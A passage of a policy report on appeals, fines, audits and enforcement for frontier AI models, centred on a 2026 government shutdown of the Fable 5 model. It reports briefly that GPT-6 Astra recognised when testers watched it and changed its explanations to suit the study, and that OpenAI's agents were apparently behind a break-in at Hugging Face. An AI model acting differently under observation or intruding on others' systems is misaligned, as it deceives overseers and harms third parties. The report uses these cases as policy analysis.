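OpenAI's customers would have had to prove that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts, but the Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had policies and motives of their own. OpenAI's customers could have pointed to the company's own statement that the government had asked for the limited preview, but they would have had only 13 days before the public launch ended the dispute.

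### Rights under the AI Act

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, inform the company without delay and explain how to appeal. Before acting, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

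If the European Commission had told Anthropic on Friday 12 June that it planned to restrict Fable 5, Anthropic would have had until 26 June to respond under the normal procedure, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the American order. Under the urgent procedure, the Commission could have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to give its grounds.

Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. Article 101 also requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act setting out detailed procedures and safeguards for these cases. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a company access to its own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. A developer could therefore expect to see the test results against it, though perhaps not a whistleblower's name or a competitor's trade secrets.

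A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision. The court can review only acts with binding legal effects, but a "request" under Article 93 should count, since the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A customer would have more trouble bringing a case, because it must usually show that the decision concerns it individually, and it may be one user among millions. Legion therefore had a better chance of having its case heard in Washington than it would have had at the General Court.

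Challenging the decision in court does not suspend it. The court's president can suspend it if the company has a serious case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has interests that outweigh those against suspension. Financial losses rarely count as irreparable unless they threaten the company's survival. The best precedent is the Microsoft case. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft asked for a suspension that June, the president refused in December, and the court upheld that part of the decision in 2007.

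The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase fines. For other decisions, they check legality and leave the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions. A developer could therefore get a more thorough review of a modest fine than of an order to retrain a model, even if the retraining cost far more.

### Approval and review in Britain

Britain has no law for ordering changes to frontier models, but its surveillance law provides an example of how a judge can review an order before it takes effect. A Judicial Commissioner reviews a technical capability notice using the principles of judicial review. The commissioner examines whether the Home Secretary could properly conclude that the notice was necessary and proportionate, and does not simply substitute a personal view.

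The same Act has a faster procedure for urgent interception warrants. A minister can issue the warrant at once, and a commissioner must approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day afterwards. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses. This procedure would suit an emergency order against an AI model better than the ordinary one for notices.

A company can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The tribunal can demand documents from the government, examine secret evidence without the company present, and appoint a lawyer to help test that evidence. It can make interim orders, cancel an unlawful measure and award compensation. Either side can appeal on important points of law. Cases can be slow. Apple first went to the tribunal in 2025, and the full hearing is not due until 2027.

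### Appeals under the two House bills

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could request an expedited administrative hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could then review the order, and its decision could be appealed. Requiring the Secretary to justify the order would be an improvement on APA review, in which the challenger normally has to show that the agency was wrong.

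The process could still be too slow, because a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and might expire before a court could rule on it. In the summary, only the developer has a right to a hearing, so it is unclear what a customer like Legion could do.

The House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would add an emergency power to the Homeland Security Act. Orders from the Department of Homeland Security are normally open to review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could ask a court to decide whether an order was arbitrary and capricious, a challenge it cannot bring against export controls. The bill's orders have no expiry date, so if the Secretary refused to lift one, the company would have to persuade a judge to end it.

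### A fair procedure within hours

A proposal published in War on the Rocks calls for a narrow emergency power subject to written findings, strict time limits, proportionality and judicial review. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. Most of these protections would have delayed the Fable 5 order by a few hours at most.

Publishing criteria for an order does not delay the response to an emergency, because officials write them in advance. The Center for Data Innovation complains that no published standard explained what triggered the Fable 5 order or what satisfied the government afterwards. Officials could keep their tests secret but publish the kinds of capability and the severity of bypass that justify an order. They cannot foresee every danger, so the law could also allow orders on other grounds, with a shorter time limit.

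Written reasons need not take long to prepare, since a single page could state what the model did, who confirmed it, why a milder measure would not work and what would end the order. Secrecy is a weak reason to give the evidence only orally, as officials did in June, because a developer cannot fix a bypass without knowing how it works. Officials may still need to withhold how they learned of a foreign attacker.

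The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that BIS restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. A full evaluation would take too long in an emergency, but testers with access to the model might reproduce a known bypass in an hour or two. CAISI could confirm the bypass first and complete its evaluation while a temporary order was in force. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to enforcement. Clear criteria would reduce that fear, though probably not remove it.

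Officials should have a deadline as well as the company. If the danger allowed it, officials could give a company a day to block the affected technique, rather than the 90 minutes Anthropic had, and order a shutdown only if the company failed to do so. Once the company submitted a fix, officials might have two working days to test it. If they missed the deadline, a judge could decide whether the restriction should continue.

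Giving an order an expiry date does not delay it. Fourteen days would match the usual limit for a temporary restraining order. An order issued on 12 June would have expired on 26 June unless the department had renewed it with fuller evidence.

Judicial review is the hardest step to complete within a few hours, so it should normally come just after the order. American surveillance law already allows this in an emergency, when the Attorney General can authorise foreign intelligence surveillance and then apply to a special court within seven days. Under the British limit for urgent warrants, a judge would have had to confirm or cancel the Fable 5 order by Wednesday 17 June. The judge should be able to see classified evidence and hear from security-cleared lawyers for the developer. Few judges could assess a jailbreak alone, but an independent expert could help them decide whether the evidence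 was real and whether a narrower order would have been enough.

None of this would help a company that receives an informal request. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or change a model in writing, and to either name the legal power they would use if the company refused or state that they have none. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have known in June whether it was free to launch.

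## Penalties, verification and reach

Most of the duties described so far rely on developers to report on themselves. An authority can enforce them against an unwilling developer only if it can learn of a breach, prove it, punish it and reach the company. The EU can impose by far the largest fines. American state fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers, and no authority can do much about a model whose weights are already public.

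### Fines next to revenue

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The same limit applies to a provider that refuses access to its model or gives misleading information. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the 3 per cent limit, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

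California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, sets the same maximums as New York. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was.

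Members of Congress have proposed daily fines instead. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company without a working shutdown capability would pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order would pay up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $10 million per violation per day and make wilful violations a crime, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The copy of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on congress.wiki sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

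Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That unaudited figure equals about $192 million a day, or $133,000 a minute.

| Law and status | Maximum penalty | Equivalent at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days' revenue |
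| California SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes' revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | About 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 (takes effect 1 January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | About 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | About 1% of each day's revenue; about 10% |
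| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $10 million per violation per day | About 5% of each day's revenue |

The European figure assumes that the company's turnover was also $70 billion the year before, which isn't a safe assumption given how fast AI companies have been growing. If the previous year's turnover was $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or about three days' revenue at the current $70 billion a year.

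Suppose a company of this size releases a model two weeks early by skipping a safety report that state law requires, and the model adds 5 per cent to its revenue. It earns an extra $134 million and risks a $1 million fine. The fine alone would not stop it, though bad publicity and a lawsuit by the attorney general might. The Kill Switch Act's higher fine has a similar weakness, because a model that brought in more than about a tenth of the company's revenue would earn more each day than the fine. But for a company with revenue of $1 billion a year, the same $20 million is more than a week's revenue. Europe avoids this problem by setting fines as a percentage of revenue.

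Lawmakers in California and New York reduced their fines before the laws took their present form. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. The cuts make less difference to the largest developers than they seem to, since OpenAI's reported revenue is about $10 million every 75 minutes.

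Criminal liability probably deters companies more than any of the state fines. A wilful breach of American export controls carries a fine of up to $1 million, the same as California's maximum, and up to 20 years in prison. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but its executives could go to prison themselves. The risk of prison may help explain why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter.

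The three state penalty sections also apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company would not owe these penalties even if it skipped its transparency report or hid a critical incident. The attorney general would need another law to act against it.

### How officials learn of a breach

The developer will often be the first to know about an incident. New York requires the developer to report it within 72 hours of deciding that an incident has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe so, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. The second starting point prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its decision. New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports from public records requests, which gives a company one less reason to withhold them.

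The victim of an incident may learn of it before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Members of the public can report incidents in New York and Illinois, but officials there are required to review only the developers' reports, and reviewing the public's is optional.

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out. Illinois protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. A salesperson who notices a false safety claim falls outside that group, but according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect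 people who report violations in good faith.

California lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the State Assembly's analysis. This could be a serious gap, because developers often pay outsiders to test their models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees covered by the law can sue over retaliation without waiting for the attorney general to act, and can ask for a court order and recover their lawyers' fees.

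### What auditors can check

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which Wilson Sonsini describes as the first of their kind in the United States. The auditor must have worked with people who understand frontier model safety, and cannot have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient.

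The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, but does not have to decide whether the model is safe. An auditor can easily show that a developer made only 250 of 300 promised attempts to get past a particular safeguard, but will have trouble showing that it broke a promise to do "appropriate" testing. All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Ziosi and her co-authors list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins to implement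 SB 53.

Two new California laws, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors, could make qualified auditors easier to find. A federal proposal for auditors licensed by CAISI has met resistance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

### Proving a breach

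Some breaches are easy to prove, such as failing to post a transparency report on the company's website. It is much harder to prove that a company misled the public about a catastrophic risk, because in Illinois a false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Experts disagree about these risks, so a company can often argue that its estimate was reasonable.

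Officials can test a model themselves if they have a right of access, as the European Commission does. The Illinois law contains no similar right, so officials there depend largely on documents from the developer and its auditor.

Tests can also mislead. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, began to recognise when testers were watching it and changed its explanations to suit the study. An authority therefore also needs records of how a model behaves in ordinary use. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but such records help only if somebody can interpret them.

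### Who does the checking

New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the office can make its own rules. Large developers will share its running costs under *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). If five developers equally shared the cost of a $10 million office, each would pay $2 million a year, twice the maximum fine for a first violation. This funding makes the office less dependent on the state budget, but it still has to compete with AI companies for staff. Illinois will also charge large developers for the work of its emergency management agency.

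Both states also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The developer mainly has to identify itself, its owners and its contacts, and pay its share of the costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than three minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue. A company that never filed would also owe its unpaid share of the costs.

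Creating an office is easier than giving it technical skill. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has skilled testers but no enforcement powers.

### Foreign developers

A government can most easily pressure a foreign developer that wants local customers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws of California, New York and Illinois cover any developer whose models are accessible to users there, including practically every major frontier developer in the world. The AI Act has a similar reach. A company with large sales in Europe or the United States will usually pay a fine to protect those sales.

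A law can cover a company that has no office, staff or money in the country, but courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments. Article 54 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office. This helps if the company is willing to cooperate, but a company that ignores the rest of the Act can ignore this duty too. Article 101 provides for fines on the provider, not on its representative.

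In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order concerned privacy and did not affect copies of DeepSeek's models that people had already downloaded.

If a foreign model runs on the servers of a cloud company with local offices, officials can put pressure on that company more easily than on the model's developer, though they need a law that covers hosts. The American state penalties apply only to developers. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the provider's duties if the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU.

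Foreign laboratories with few sales can also fall below the American states' revenue threshold and avoid the states' main penalties. But the threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory inside a large group such as Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, would probably exceed it.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control, since anyone can share copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that removing the refusals gives users access to abilities the model already has, without adding new ones.

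### How long a restriction keeps a capability scarce

Restricting a closed model gains only limited time if open-weight developers soon match it. In a September 2026 report cited by Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American models.

If a government suspends a closed model on its release day, when no other model can match it, a lag of about 125 days means anyone could download a comparable model after roughly four months. The 18-day export-control order against Fable 5 lasted about a seventh of that lag, and a 30-day review would last about a quarter of it. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act followed by one final order could last 135 days, which is longer than the lag. By the end, a determined attacker could use the downloadable model instead, so the order might hinder the company's customers more.

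This estimate is rough because the lag in general capability is weak evidence of the lag in a particular dangerous skill. In the Fable 5 case, according to Anthropic, the skill was widely available. Other developers could take longer than four months to match a new skill, partly because they cannot distil a model they don't have access to.

Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has some interest in finding a small gap. American developers of closed models have the opposite interest. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of their safety concerns are genuine, but warned against letting them form a "safety cartel".

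The value of a four-month delay depends on the danger. Software makers can use the time to fix flaws, but there is no similar fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. A temporary restriction therefore seems more useful against hacking than against biological weapons, unless governments use the time to improve defences such as vaccines and disease surveillance.

### Enforcement so far

Most of these penalties are too new to have an enforcement record. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that it had used its Article 93 powers. New York and Illinois cannot have penalised anyone yet, because their laws are not in force. South Korea's government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

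California has been able to seek penalties since January 2026. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors wrote that the state was still beginning implementation and had yet to decide which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. The attorney general must sue to recover a penalty, so a case would normally become public, but the state could settle a smaller problem with a private warning.

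The most forceful action against a frontier model was a letter from the Commerce Department, which got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off without a fine. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company, its executives were subject to American criminal law, and it ran both models on servers it controlled. The same letter would have achieved very little if sent to a foreign laboratory that had already published its weights.
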